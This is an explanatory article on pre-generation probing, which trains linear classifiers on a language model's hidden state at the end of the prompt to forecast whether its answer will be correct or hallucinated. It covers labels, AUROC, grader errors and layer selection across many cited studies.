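# Predicting a Language Model's Behavior from Its Hidden States Before It Generates

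## What a probe reads before the first word is generated

Pre-generation probing is a method for predicting what a large language model will do with a prompt before it starts its reply. The model first processes the whole prompt, producing a large set of internal numbers for every piece of the text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict an outcome from some of those numbers, for example whether the answer will be correct or whether the model will invent a fact, refuse, or comply with a harmful request. Training the probe does not change the language model.

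In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a language model attempted 444 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. For each task, the probe received a single vector of 2,560 numbers that the model computed before it wrote any code. Given one task that the model later solved and one that it later failed, the probe scored the solved task higher about 88 percent of the time. A predictor that used only the length of the prompt did so 66 percent of the time.

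The method needs access to the model's internals, so most published experiments use models whose weights anyone can download. Those models are mostly small by the standards of 2026, with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters.

### From prompt to first token

Most current text generators are decoder-only transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe part by part. The model splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a vector from a learned table. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which mixes in information from other positions in the text, and then a feedforward network, which transforms the result at each position separately. Neither step overwrites the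 vector. Each one adds its output to what was already there, so a vector h that enters a layer leaves it as h′:

u = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h′ = u + feedforward(u)

A hidden state is the vector a model holds at one token and one layer. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the small models in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 2,048 numbers. Counting the starting vector, the model has 29 vectors for every token of the prompt.

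Attention in these models runs in one direction, so the state at a given token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In a prompt that begins "Who won the Academy Award", the state at "Who" is the same whichever award or year comes later. At the top layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get one score for each entry in its vocabulary, which has about 152,000 entries in Qwen3-1.7B. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the model uses them to choose its next token.

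*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes two phases in answering a request. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all positions of the prompt in parallel in a single pass, which yields the first output token. In the second, called decode, it generates one token at a time, passing each new token through all the layers to get the next, until it produces a special token that ends the reply. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) explains that during prefill the model also stores intermediate results for every prompt token, known as keys and values, which later tokens attend to so that the model doesn't have to recompute the prompt.

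A pre-generation probe reads only states that the model computes during prefill, while a response probe reads states at tokens the model has generated. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which studies made-up answers to questions in mixed Hindi and English, used both kinds on the same replies because they test different things. The pre-generation probe tests whether the model already carries a signal that it may be about to hallucinate, and the response probe, applied at the end of the answer, tests whether the representation of the finished text reflects its faithfulness.

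### Why the last token of the prompt

Pre-generation probes usually read the prompt-final state, meaning the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. This is mainly because attention is one-way, so the last token is the first position whose state can draw on the entire prompt. The reply also starts from this position, since a single matrix multiplication turns the top-layer state there into scores for the first output token. Kazei adds a reason not to probe later. Once the model starts writing, its output is fed back as input, so the states at those tokens mix information from the prompt with information from the text already generated.

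An experiment also supports this choice. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) had a model reason in writing before answering questions from a multiple-choice dataset, and trained probes at every token of the question to predict its eventual answer. Probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing. Predictions improved steadily after that, then jumped at the final tokens.

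The hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities for the first output token. From the second token on, the model also uses the stored keys and values of every prompt token and the tokens it has generated so far. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that this one vector can predict how a long reply turns out, and only experiments can show whether it does.

The last token of a chat model's prompt is rarely a word that the user typed. The software wraps each message in a fixed template of markers that show whose turn it is, and the prompt ends with the markers that introduce the model's reply. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) lists these endings for several model families. Qwen2.5's prompt ends with a marker that closes the user's turn, a marker that opens a new one, the word "assistant" and a line break. GPT-OSS, from OpenAI,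 ends its prompt with the word "assistant". The prompt for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ends with an assistant marker and the tag that opens its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. A probe on DeepSeek-R1's hidden state at the last prompt token therefore reads that state before the model has written any reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), which forecasts whether a reasoning model will call an external tool, takes its first reading at the same kind of point, just before the first thinking token, and takes later readings along the chain of thought for comparison.

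The line break after the word "assistant" is the same token in every prompt, so it starts with the same vector, and any difference between prompts at that position must come through attention. The layer-by-layer results in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) are consistent with this. Ding and Zhang trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to recover which answer the evidence in a yes/no question supports. At this token, the last in the prompt, a probe on the starting vector scored 50 percent, the same as a coin flip. After four layers, a probe at the same token scored 98.8 percent.

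Researchers probe slightly different tokens. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses the last template token, fixed in advance, for its Qwen and Llama models. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried several of the closing template tokens and chose one by cross-validation. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), on detecting malicious instructions planted in the material that an AI agent reads, uses the token after the assistant marker, and that token's position varies with the template.

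### The probe

The word "probe" in this sense goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image-recognition networks. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's output to see how easily it could pick out the right category. They compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, which take readings without influencing what they measure. Probes on language models work the same way, with the model's weights frozen and only the probe trained.

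To train one for forecasting, a researcher needs a set of prompts, the prompt-final state for each, and a label for what the model went on to do, for instance whether it answered correctly. Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and add up the products. Logistic regression is the usual way to find the weights. A simpler way needs no optimization at all, only averages, and Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used it to forecast whether models would answer trivia questions correctly. They took the mean hidden state over the questions that the model got right and the mean over those it got wrong. The difference between them, correct minus incorrect, is a direction w. If m is the midpoint between the two means, a new hidden state h gets the score

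score(h) = (h − m) · w / |w|

The score measures how far h lies from the midpoint along the line joining the two means, with positive values on the "correct" side.

Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, and the mean state is (2, 1) for correct answers and (0, 1) for incorrect ones. Then w = (2, 0), its length |w| is 2, and the midpoint m is (1, 1). If a new prompt's hidden state is (1.6, 0.3), subtracting the midpoint gives (0.6, −0.7). The dot product with w is 1.2, and dividing by 2 gives a score of 0.6. This is above zero, so the probe predicts a correct answer. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score because it is the same in both means. A state of (0.3, 5) would score −0.7, which predicts an incorrect answer, even though its second coordinate is far from both means. A real probe does the same arithmetic with thousands of coordinates, which takes very little compute compared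 with the prefill that the model has to run anyway.

Different fitting methods can give quite different directions on the same data. Kazei fitted a difference-of-means probe and a logistic regression probe to separate refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B and found an angle of 63 degrees between their directions. The difference of means joins the centers of the two groups and ignores how each group spreads around its center, while logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates individual cases. Either can predict well, so it is risky to treat a single probe's direction as the one place where a model represents refusal or correctness.

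### Measuring a forecast

The standard measure of a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 to three prompts that the model answered correctly, and 0.1 and −0.8 to two that it got wrong. There are six ways to pair a correctly answered prompt with an incorrectly answered one, and the correctly answered prompt scores higher in all but one (−0.1 against 0.1). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The 88 percent in the programming example above is an AUROC of 0.881.

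Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-20B solved 92 percent of the mathematics problems in the tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, judged by its majority answer over five attempts. Someone who predicted "correct" every time would be right 92 percent of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.64, so it carried some information about which problems the model would get wrong, but not much.

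AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a perfect AUROC even if every probability it reports is far too high. AUROC also does not provide the cutoff needed to act on a forecast.

### Where the idea came from

The approach dates from July 2022, when Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They took the estimate at the last token of the question, as most later work does. But they fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, so theirs was not a probe on a frozen model.

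A parallel line of work studied finished statements. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) took questions, filled in both "Yes" and "No" as answers, and searched without labels for a direction in the hidden states that consistently treated the two versions as opposites. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, fed models thousands of true and false sentences and trained a classifier on the hidden states. On topics not seen in training, it labeled an average of 71 to 83 percent of sentences correctly, depending on the model. Judging existing text in this way is a different task from predicting what a model will generate.

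For some time, most work studied finished statements. When Ashok and May trained probes on input tokens alone in early 2025, they described this as departing from the standard practice of also using the states of generated tokens. One reason for the delay may be practical. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who name the Anthropic study as one of the two closest to their own, point out that it tested older proprietary models and came without code for replicating it.

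### What is in dispute

Later studies disagree less about whether these forecasts beat chance than about how to interpret them. Accuracy varies considerably across behaviors and also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. In one of Ashok and May's examples, a model answers a multiple-choice question about what osteoclasts do. It writes two sentences about cells that break down bone before it names option B, and the probe has to predict B from a hidden state that precedes both sentences.

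A probe's forecast has to beat one made from the prompt alone. Kazei asks whether a probe reads the model's state or only the question. In that study, all 147 refusals by Qwen3-1.7B came on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. A program that searched the prompt for recent years would have predicted some of the refusals without access to the model.

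The hardest question is whether the model has already settled an outcome that a probe can predict. A hidden state can contain information that doesn't determine the output. Ding and Zhang gave models questions about invented worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On each of eight models, their probe found the answer supported by the prompt's evidence at least 96.9 percent of the time, while the models' own yes/no answers were right between 35 and 52.5 percent of the time. An outcome can also depend on a word that the model picks along the way. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". Each word is plausible given the ones before it, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true endings remain after "smallest". Given that opening in 2023, GPT-4 falsely called Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system.

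## Building the probe: labels, position and layer

To build a pre-generation probe, a researcher collects prompts, runs prefill on each one and stores the prompt-final state, samples one or more responses, grades them, fits the probe to predict the grades from the stored states, and tests it on prompts not used in training. Fitting the probe takes very little compute. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about 160 hours of GPU time, most of it to run the models and store their hidden states, and then fitted a probe on 10,000 stored states in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. How good a probe looks depends mostly on the choice of label, token and layer.

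The prompts have to produce enough of both outcomes for the probe to learn from. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues picked datasets on which their models scored in the middle range, and they avoided multiple-choice questions because a lucky guess would count as a correct answer. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, 178 of the 444 first attempts passed, so both outcomes were well represented. By contrast, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, one of the models that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested, solved only 14 percent of its LiveCodeBench tasks even with five attempts at each. At that rate, about 64 of its 458 training tasks would be solved.

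### From responses to a label

Suppose the correct answer to a math problem is 12. The model's greedy response, which takes the most probable token at every step, ends in 15. Five rollouts, sampled from the model's probabilities, end in 12, 12, 15, 9 and 7. Researchers have several ways to turn these responses into a label, and they give different results.

| Label | How to compute it | Value for this prompt |
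|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Grade the greedy response | Wrong |
| Success rate | Take the share of K rollouts that are correct | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Majority vote | Grade the most common answer among K rollouts | Correct |
| Pass@K | Check whether at least one of K rollouts is correct | Correct |
| Semantic entropy | Measure how far the meanings of the K answers spread | 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.61 |

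The success rate estimates p, the probability that a sampled response to the prompt is correct. With K rollouts, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/K). If p is 0.8, the standard error is 0.18 with five rollouts and 0.06 with fifty. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 rollouts per math problem for their small Qwen models but only five for GPT-OSS-20B, which takes more compute to run. The rank correlation (1 is a perfect ranking) between their probes' predictions and the success rates was 0.64 for the Qwen math models and 0.40 to 0.58 for GPT-OSS-20B. The noisier labels for GPT-OSS-20B may explain part of that difference.

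The rollouts should also all come from the same process. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), which estimates success rates at points along a model's reasoning, combined one greedy response with K − 1 sampled ones. This makes the expected estimate depend on K, even for the same prompt. If the sampled responses succeed 30 percent of the time and K is 8, the expected estimate is 0.39 when the greedy response is correct and 0.26 when it is wrong. If K is 16, the expected estimates are 0.34 and 0.28.

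Lugoloobi and colleagues compared greedy labels with majority votes over five rollouts. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the linear probe's AUROC, averaged over three sets of math problems, was 0.84 on greedy labels and 0.76 on majority votes. They suggest that greedy decoding makes the target less noisy, but the results for each set give little support to this. On MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems in its test set, the two labels gave 0.837 and 0.838. Most of the gap comes from the 2025 edition of AIME, a contest exam with 30 problems. The greedy run solved two of them and the majority vote solved five, so the greedy AUROC could change a lot by chance.

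The right label depends on how the model will run in practice. If a product samples one response to each request, the outcome to predict is the success rate. If it samples five and submits the most common answer, the outcome is whether the majority vote is correct. For a coding agent that can run tests on several attempts, it is pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. If the product decodes greedily, the greedy label is exact, since the same prompt always gives the same response.

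### Semantic entropy as a label

All of these labels except semantic entropy require someone to know the right answer. Semantic entropy measures only whether the model's answers agree with each other. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict it. They sampled ten responses to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are, and grouped the responses by meaning. Two responses belong to the same group if each one implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. A second language model judges whether one response implies another. If n_k of the N responses fall into group k, the group's share is p_k = n_k/N, and the semantic entropy is

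H = −Σ p_k log p_k

(The paper's formula for the share divides by the number of groups instead of N, which must be a mistake, because the shares would not add up to 1.) In the example above, the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so H = 1.33 with natural logarithms. If all five rollouts had ended in 15, the single group would have a share of 1 and H would be 0, even though every answer would be wrong. A probe trained on this label learns to predict whether the model's answers will vary between rollouts, which matches whether the model will be wrong only to the extent that its mistakes are inconsistent.

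Kossen and colleagues converted the entropies into two classes, high and low, so that they could fit a logistic regression and compare it with a probe trained on correctness. To make each class as uniform as possible, they chose the threshold that minimized the sum of squared distances between each prompt's entropy and the mean entropy of its class. With entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 1.9, a threshold between 0.2 and 1.5 gives a total of 0.10, while one between 1.5 and 1.9 gives 1.49. Splitting the prompts into equal halves worked nearly as well. For most of the experiments with sentence-length answers, they also left prompts between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy out of the training set, which gave a mild improvement.

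Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted the label almost as well from the hidden state at the end of the prompt as from the end of the finished answer. But on BioASQ, a biomedical question set, probes on Llama-2-7B scored very high even in the early layers, and the researchers suspect that the probes were mostly recognizing yes/no questions. BioASQ contains many of these, and they tend to have low entropy because they allow few distinct answers.

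### Soft targets

A hard label is 0 or 1. A soft target is a fraction, such as the success rate, that the probe learns to reproduce. The standard training loss for a probabilistic classifier accepts either. If y is the target and q is the probe's predicted probability, the loss for one prompt is

loss = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

and for any y it is smallest when q equals y. Because the loss is linear in y, training on the average of several hard labels amounts to training on each of them separately. Kadavath and colleagues used this in 2022. They sampled 30 answers to each question and stored every answer as a separate training example with its own right-or-wrong label, which approximates a soft target with many hard ones. The labels were noisy enough that they needed unusually large training batches.

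Miftakhova and Zaytsev argue explicitly for soft targets in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (June 2026). They point out that a greedy label can be far from the model's actual error rate. Suppose the model gives the correct answer with a probability of 15 percent and spreads the rest over many wrong answers, none above 5 percent. The greedy response will usually be correct, while a sampled response will be wrong 85 percent of the time. They also prove that, of all unbiased estimates of the error probability, the share of wrong answers among N independent samples has the lowest variance. This is because the number of wrong answers follows a binomial distribution and contains all the information in the samples about that probability. The proof assumes that the grader makes no mistakes.

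Their experiment used five models with up to about nine billion parameters and three sets of questions: SQuAD, which asks about a given passage; Natural Questions, which come from web searches; and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to make the soft targets. Their probe read a learned weighted average over all the prompt's tokens, rather than the prompt-final state alone. Training it on soft targets instead of greedy labels raised its AUROC by an average of 0.027 across the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was from 0.544 to 0.625, for Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA. In two combinations, both kinds of label gave the same score to four decimal places, which is odd for probes trained separately.

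Other results make the size of the gain less certain. In a test of how many samples are needed, the AUROC for Llama-2-7B on HotpotQA rose from 0.575 with three samples to 0.591 with ten. In the main comparison, with the same model, dataset and number of samples, it was 0.655 with soft labels and 0.601 with greedy labels, so the variation between runs is as large as the gain from soft labels. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, soft labels lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.744 to 0.570. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was close to guessing with either label. Kossen and colleagues also tried soft labels, mapping semantic entropy to a range from 0 to 1, and found no improvement in early results.

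Miftakhova and Zaytsev also bound how much sampling noise can distort training. With m prompts and N samples per prompt, the noise term shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mN), so one sampled answer to each of 10,000 prompts gives the same noise term as ten answers to each of 1,000. If new prompts are easy to find, the bound gives no reason to sample the same prompt repeatedly for training. Repeated samples are more useful when prompts are scarce, and in testing, where they show how close a forecast came to the model's actual success rate.

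### The ceiling that sampling sets

A model that samples its responses can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same prompt. The model computes the prompt-final state before it samples anything, so the state is the same on both attempts and no probe on it can distinguish them.

The law of total variance shows how much this costs. Let Y be 1 if a response is correct and 0 if it is not, and let p(x) be the probability of a correct response to prompt x. For a fixed prompt, Y behaves like a biased coin with mean p(x) and variance p(x)(1 − p(x)). Over all prompts, the variance of Y is the variance of these means plus the mean of these variances:

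Var(Y) = Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]

Var(p(x)) is the variance between prompts, which exists because some prompts are harder for the model than others. E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] is the variance between rollouts of the same prompt. A pre-generation probe can explain only the variance between prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much rewording a prompt changes a model's score, uses the same identity with an extra term for the rewording.

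Suppose a model succeeds 80 percent of the time on half of its prompts and 30 percent of the time on the other half. Its overall success rate is 0.55, so the variance of the outcome Y is Var(Y) = 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Each prompt's success probability p(x) is 0.25 from the mean, so Var(p(x)) = 0.0625. The remaining variance, between rollouts of the same prompt, is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.185. Only about a quarter of the total variance can therefore be predicted before generation.

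A forecaster that knows p(x) exactly, tested on one sampled response per prompt, has an AUROC of about 0.75, and no predictor that sees only the prompt can do better. Easy prompts produce 73 percent (0.40/0.55) of the correct responses, and hard prompts produce 78 percent (0.35/0.45) of the incorrect ones. The probability that a random correct response comes from an easy prompt and a random incorrect one from a hard prompt is therefore 0.73 × 0.78 = 0.57, and the forecaster ranks these pairs correctly. In another 37 percent of pairs, both responses come from the same kind of prompt, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. Adding the two contributions, before rounding, gives 0.566 + 0.187 = 0.753.

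The same forecaster would score differently with a different label. Its AUROC rises to 0.89 if each prompt's label records whether at least three of five rollouts were correct, and to above 0.99 if it records whether more than half of 50 were correct. AUROCs from studies with different labels are therefore not directly comparable, and a probe that scores 0.75 on single sampled responses can be better than one that scores 0.85 on majority votes. Greedy labels don't vary between rollouts, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note about their own temperature-zero experiments, and in principle the prompt determines them completely. In practice, whether the greedy answer is right can depend on a tiny difference between the probabilities of two tokens, which a linear probe may not pick up.

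A probe can predict some of the variance between rollouts if it reads the response as well as the prompt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on answers that had not yet stated a result after 48 tokens. A predictor using the end-of-prompt hidden state and some surface features had an AUROC of 0.709. Adding hidden states from the opening of the answer raised the AUROC to 0.758, with a 95 percent interval for the gain of 0.008 to 0.089.

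### Graders and their mistakes

Every correctness label depends on a grader. For math, a program extracts the final answer and checks whether it exactly matches the reference, and for code, a program runs unit tests. Both checks are reliable, but they can fail a response for reasons other than a wrong solution. In the study of 444 programming tasks, the model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt. Code cut off at this limit fails its tests, so the label partly depends on whether the solution fits within the limit. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as incorrect, which puts honest abstentions in the same class as confident mistakes. Behaviors that a program can read directly from the text are the easiest to label. Ashok and May trained probes to predict which option a model would choose and whether its output would follow a required format, and neither label needed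 a human grader.

Free-form answers to factual questions are harder to label, since a correct answer can take many forms. A quick method is to measure word overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order, and a common rule marks an answer as wrong if its score falls below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this rule with the judgments of three human annotators on 200 answers from Mistral-7B, deliberately including cases where ROUGE-L and a language-model judge, GPT-4o mini, disagreed. The annotators considered only 40 percent of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong to be wrong, compared with 74 percent of those marked by the judge. Both methods caught 96 percent of the answers that the annotators considered wrong.

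The choice of grader can change which detectors appear to work. When *The Illusion of Progress* replaced ROUGE-L with the judge, the AUROC of a detector based on the probabilities of the generated tokens fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same questions it barely changed, from 0.709 to 0.700, and on Llama's answers to trivia questions it rose from 0.733 to 0.789. The detector is not trained on the labels, so these changes come only from the scoring. Much of the problem is length. ROUGE-L penalizes long answers even when they are correct, so a detector that responds to length appears to detect errors. This would affect a probe trained on such labels in both training and testing, since the length of an answer can often be predicted from the question.

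Labels from a language model can also be inaccurate. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a leading commercial model's labels were only 74.9 percent accurate on TRIVIA+, its benchmark of answers based on supplied documents. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), switching from a word-overlap grader to a small Llama judge raised the share of answers marked correct from 25.9 to 54.6 percent on the same 790 questions, but the AUROC of the uncertainty measure rose only from 0.571 to 0.599, well within the error bars.

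Some arithmetic shows what grading errors do to a probe's score. Suppose that correct and incorrect answers are equally common and that the grader flips a share e of the labels at random. If the probe's AUROC on the true labels is A, its measured AUROC is

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

A probe with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score 0.675 against a judge that is wrong at random a quarter of the time. Random errors make a probe look worse than it is. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the probe can learn the pattern. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a logistic regression on word frequencies to sort texts into 12 topics. Replacing 20 percent of the training labels at random lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, while replacing 20 percent with the topic most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 10.1 points. At 40 percent, the losses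 were 19.5 and 35.1 points. This classifier used word frequencies and not hidden states, but it is the same kind of linear model as most probes.

Sampling more responses doesn't fix systematic grading errors. If the grader always rejects a correct answer because of unexpected phrasing, ten rollouts with that phrasing give a measured error rate of 100 percent. Miftakhova and Zaytsev acknowledge that such errors would invalidate their proof. Their grader accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or is close enough to it in wording and meaning, and they say it occasionally makes mistakes.

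### Which token

Lugoloobi and colleagues used validation data to choose which closing template token to probe, and the best one differed between models. For GPT-OSS-20B it was often the last token. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on three of four datasets, it was the token four places before the last, which marks the end of the user's turn. All of these tokens come after the whole question, so attention can bring the same information to each, and the best position has to be found by experiment.

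Miftakhova and Zaytsev avoid the choice by reading every prompt token. Their attention probe learns a vector q and gives token j, with hidden state h_j, the weight

a_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k)

A logistic regression then takes the weighted average Σ a_j h_j as input. On SQuAD, where the important sentence can be anywhere in the prompt's passage, this probe's AUROC was 0.08 to 0.18 higher than a linear probe's when both were trained on greedy labels. The linear probe used the plain average of all prompt tokens' hidden states at the model's top layer, so the comparison shows that a learned average is better than a plain one, but not that it beats the prompt-final state from a well-chosen layer.

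### Which layer, and how to choose it honestly

Early layers predict poorly in nearly every study that tested them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that AUROC leveled off around the middle of the network, with the best layer usually between the middle and the top. Ashok and May used layer 18 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B for most of their experiments and found that whether middle or late layers do better depends on the task. The best layer also depends on the label. For Llama-2-7B, Kossen and colleagues got their best results for semantic entropy from the last five layers and for correctness from layers 18 to 22. Semantic entropy was more often easiest to predict from middle layers when the model had to write a full sentence. They attribute this to the layers near the top mainly representing the next token, which in a sentence may be only an article or a pronoun.

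Since the best layer varies, researchers try many, which biases the reported result upward. Each layer's AUROC depends partly on chance, so the highest of 30 layers' scores on a test set is likely to be inflated. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured this effect incidentally. It shuffled the correctness labels in the training data of a medical question-answering task, which destroyed any real signal, and retrained its probes for four models and four styles of wording. The AUROC averaged over all layers was 0.488, about what guessing gives. The best layer in each case averaged 0.557 and reached 0.622 in one. With the real labels, the probes scored between 0.71 and 0.77, so they did detect a real signal. But the 0.07 gained only by choosing a layer is larger than many of the differences between methods that papers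 report.

The remedy is to choose the layer without looking at the test prompts. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions for choosing the layer and used them for nothing else. With only 444 tasks, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* could not spare any and used nested cross-validation:

1. Set aside a random 20 percent of the tasks as a test set.
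2. Split the other 80 percent into five parts. For each of eight layers and five regularization strengths, train on four parts and score the fifth, rotating through all five.
3. Take the combination with the best average score, refit it on the whole 80 percent, and score it once on the test set.
4. Repeat the procedure with 50 different random splits and average the results.

This takes about 10,000 fits, which is feasible because each takes little compute. The result of 0.881 estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The procedure chose layer 30 of 36 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight. The scores of the eight layers, all from the top quarter of the network, differed by no more than 0.005, so the choice hardly mattered here.

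When the validation set is small, the best-scoring probe configuration can win by luck. Lugoloobi and colleagues chose among all layers, several template tokens and eight regularization strengths, which gives more than 1,000 combinations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH, with 1,500 validation problems, their probe for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.850 on validation and 0.860 on test. On AIME, with 149 validation problems and 30 test problems, it scored 0.761 and 0.286. The model solves over 90 percent of the AIME problems, so the test set contained only one or two failures for the probe to rank.

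The training and test data also have to be split by prompt. All rollouts of a prompt share the same prompt-final state, so if a prompt has rollouts in both sets, the probe is tested on an input it was trained on and can score well by memorizing prompts.

### Probe form, regularization and number of examples

A probe on Qwen3-4B has 2,560 weights, and 80 percent of 444 tasks leaves 355 examples to fit them. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually separate the training set perfectly, whatever the labels. Regularization prevents this by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss, so that the probe minimizes

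average loss + λ |w|²

where w is the vector of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The programming study also standardized each coordinate and applied principal component analysis, which replaces the coordinates with a smaller number of combinations that keep 95 percent of the variation. It fitted both steps on training data only. The procedure most often selected the strongest penalty on offer. A difference-of-means probe has no such setting, because it estimates nothing except two averages.

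More flexible probes have helped little. The medical study found that a small neural network gained 0.037 in AUROC on average over a linear probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues report a larger gain for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, from 0.64 to 0.76, and conclude that long reasoning preserves the signal but makes it harder for a linear probe to read. Their results for each dataset give little support for that conclusion, because the neural network's entire advantage comes from the 30 AIME problems. The linear probe scored higher on both MATH (0.855 against 0.823) and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems (0.680 against 0.610).

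Probes need few training examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on subsets of 48,540 trivia questions. Performance was solid with 160 questions, and 2,560 matched the full set. Probes on larger models needed fewer examples. Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 were often enough, and Kossen and colleagues trained on 1,000 to 2,000. The number of examples of the rarer outcome probably matters more than the total, since a difference-of-means probe cannot accurately estimate the average of a class from very few examples. More examples also don't help when the signal is absent. The trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues stayed close to guessing on GSM8K, no matter how many trivia questions they trained it on.

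## Predicting correct answers and hallucinations

Researchers have tested forecasts of correctness mostly on short factual questions, where probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token usually reach AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.83. The range is wider in mathematics and programming, from about 0.65 to 0.91. Forecasts tend to get worse as a model reasons longer before answering.

### Factual questions

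In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. After training on trivia questions from TriviaQA, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions outside the training set. They counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were correct. A version trained on four kinds of task scored 0.873 on trivia, 0.987 on arithmetic, 0.881 on writing Python functions and 0.853 on guessing the last word of a passage. On GSM8K word problems, which were not in its training data, it scored 0.752. Since the training changed the whole model, these scores measure how well a model can learn to forecast its own success, not how much of that information was in its hidden states beforehand.

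P(IK) is the chance that a model will answer correctly, which is not always the same as knowing the answer. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for any composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three quarters of the time if it picks numbers at random.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, left the model frozen and removed the question as well. Their probe, KEEN, forecasts the share of common questions about an entity, such as Napoleon or the Empire State Building, that a model will answer correctly. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the entity's name. They then took the hidden states at the last token of the name from three neighboring layers, about three quarters of the way up the network. They rescaled each coordinate to lie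 between 0 and 1 and averaged the three states into one vector z. The probe's score is

f(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ · z))

where θ is a vector of learned weights. Training minimizes the squared difference between the score and the model's actual accuracy on questions about the entity.

The data covered 3,472 entities with an average of 5.3 questions each, and a fifth of the entities formed the test set. On six models with up to 13 billion parameters, the scores correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, which means they account for between a third and just under half of the variation in accuracy. Some of the rest is probably noise, because five questions give only a rough measure of what a model has learned about an entity. The number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page, a common measure of fame, correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. A similar probe for the accuracy of biographies that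 the models wrote reached correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

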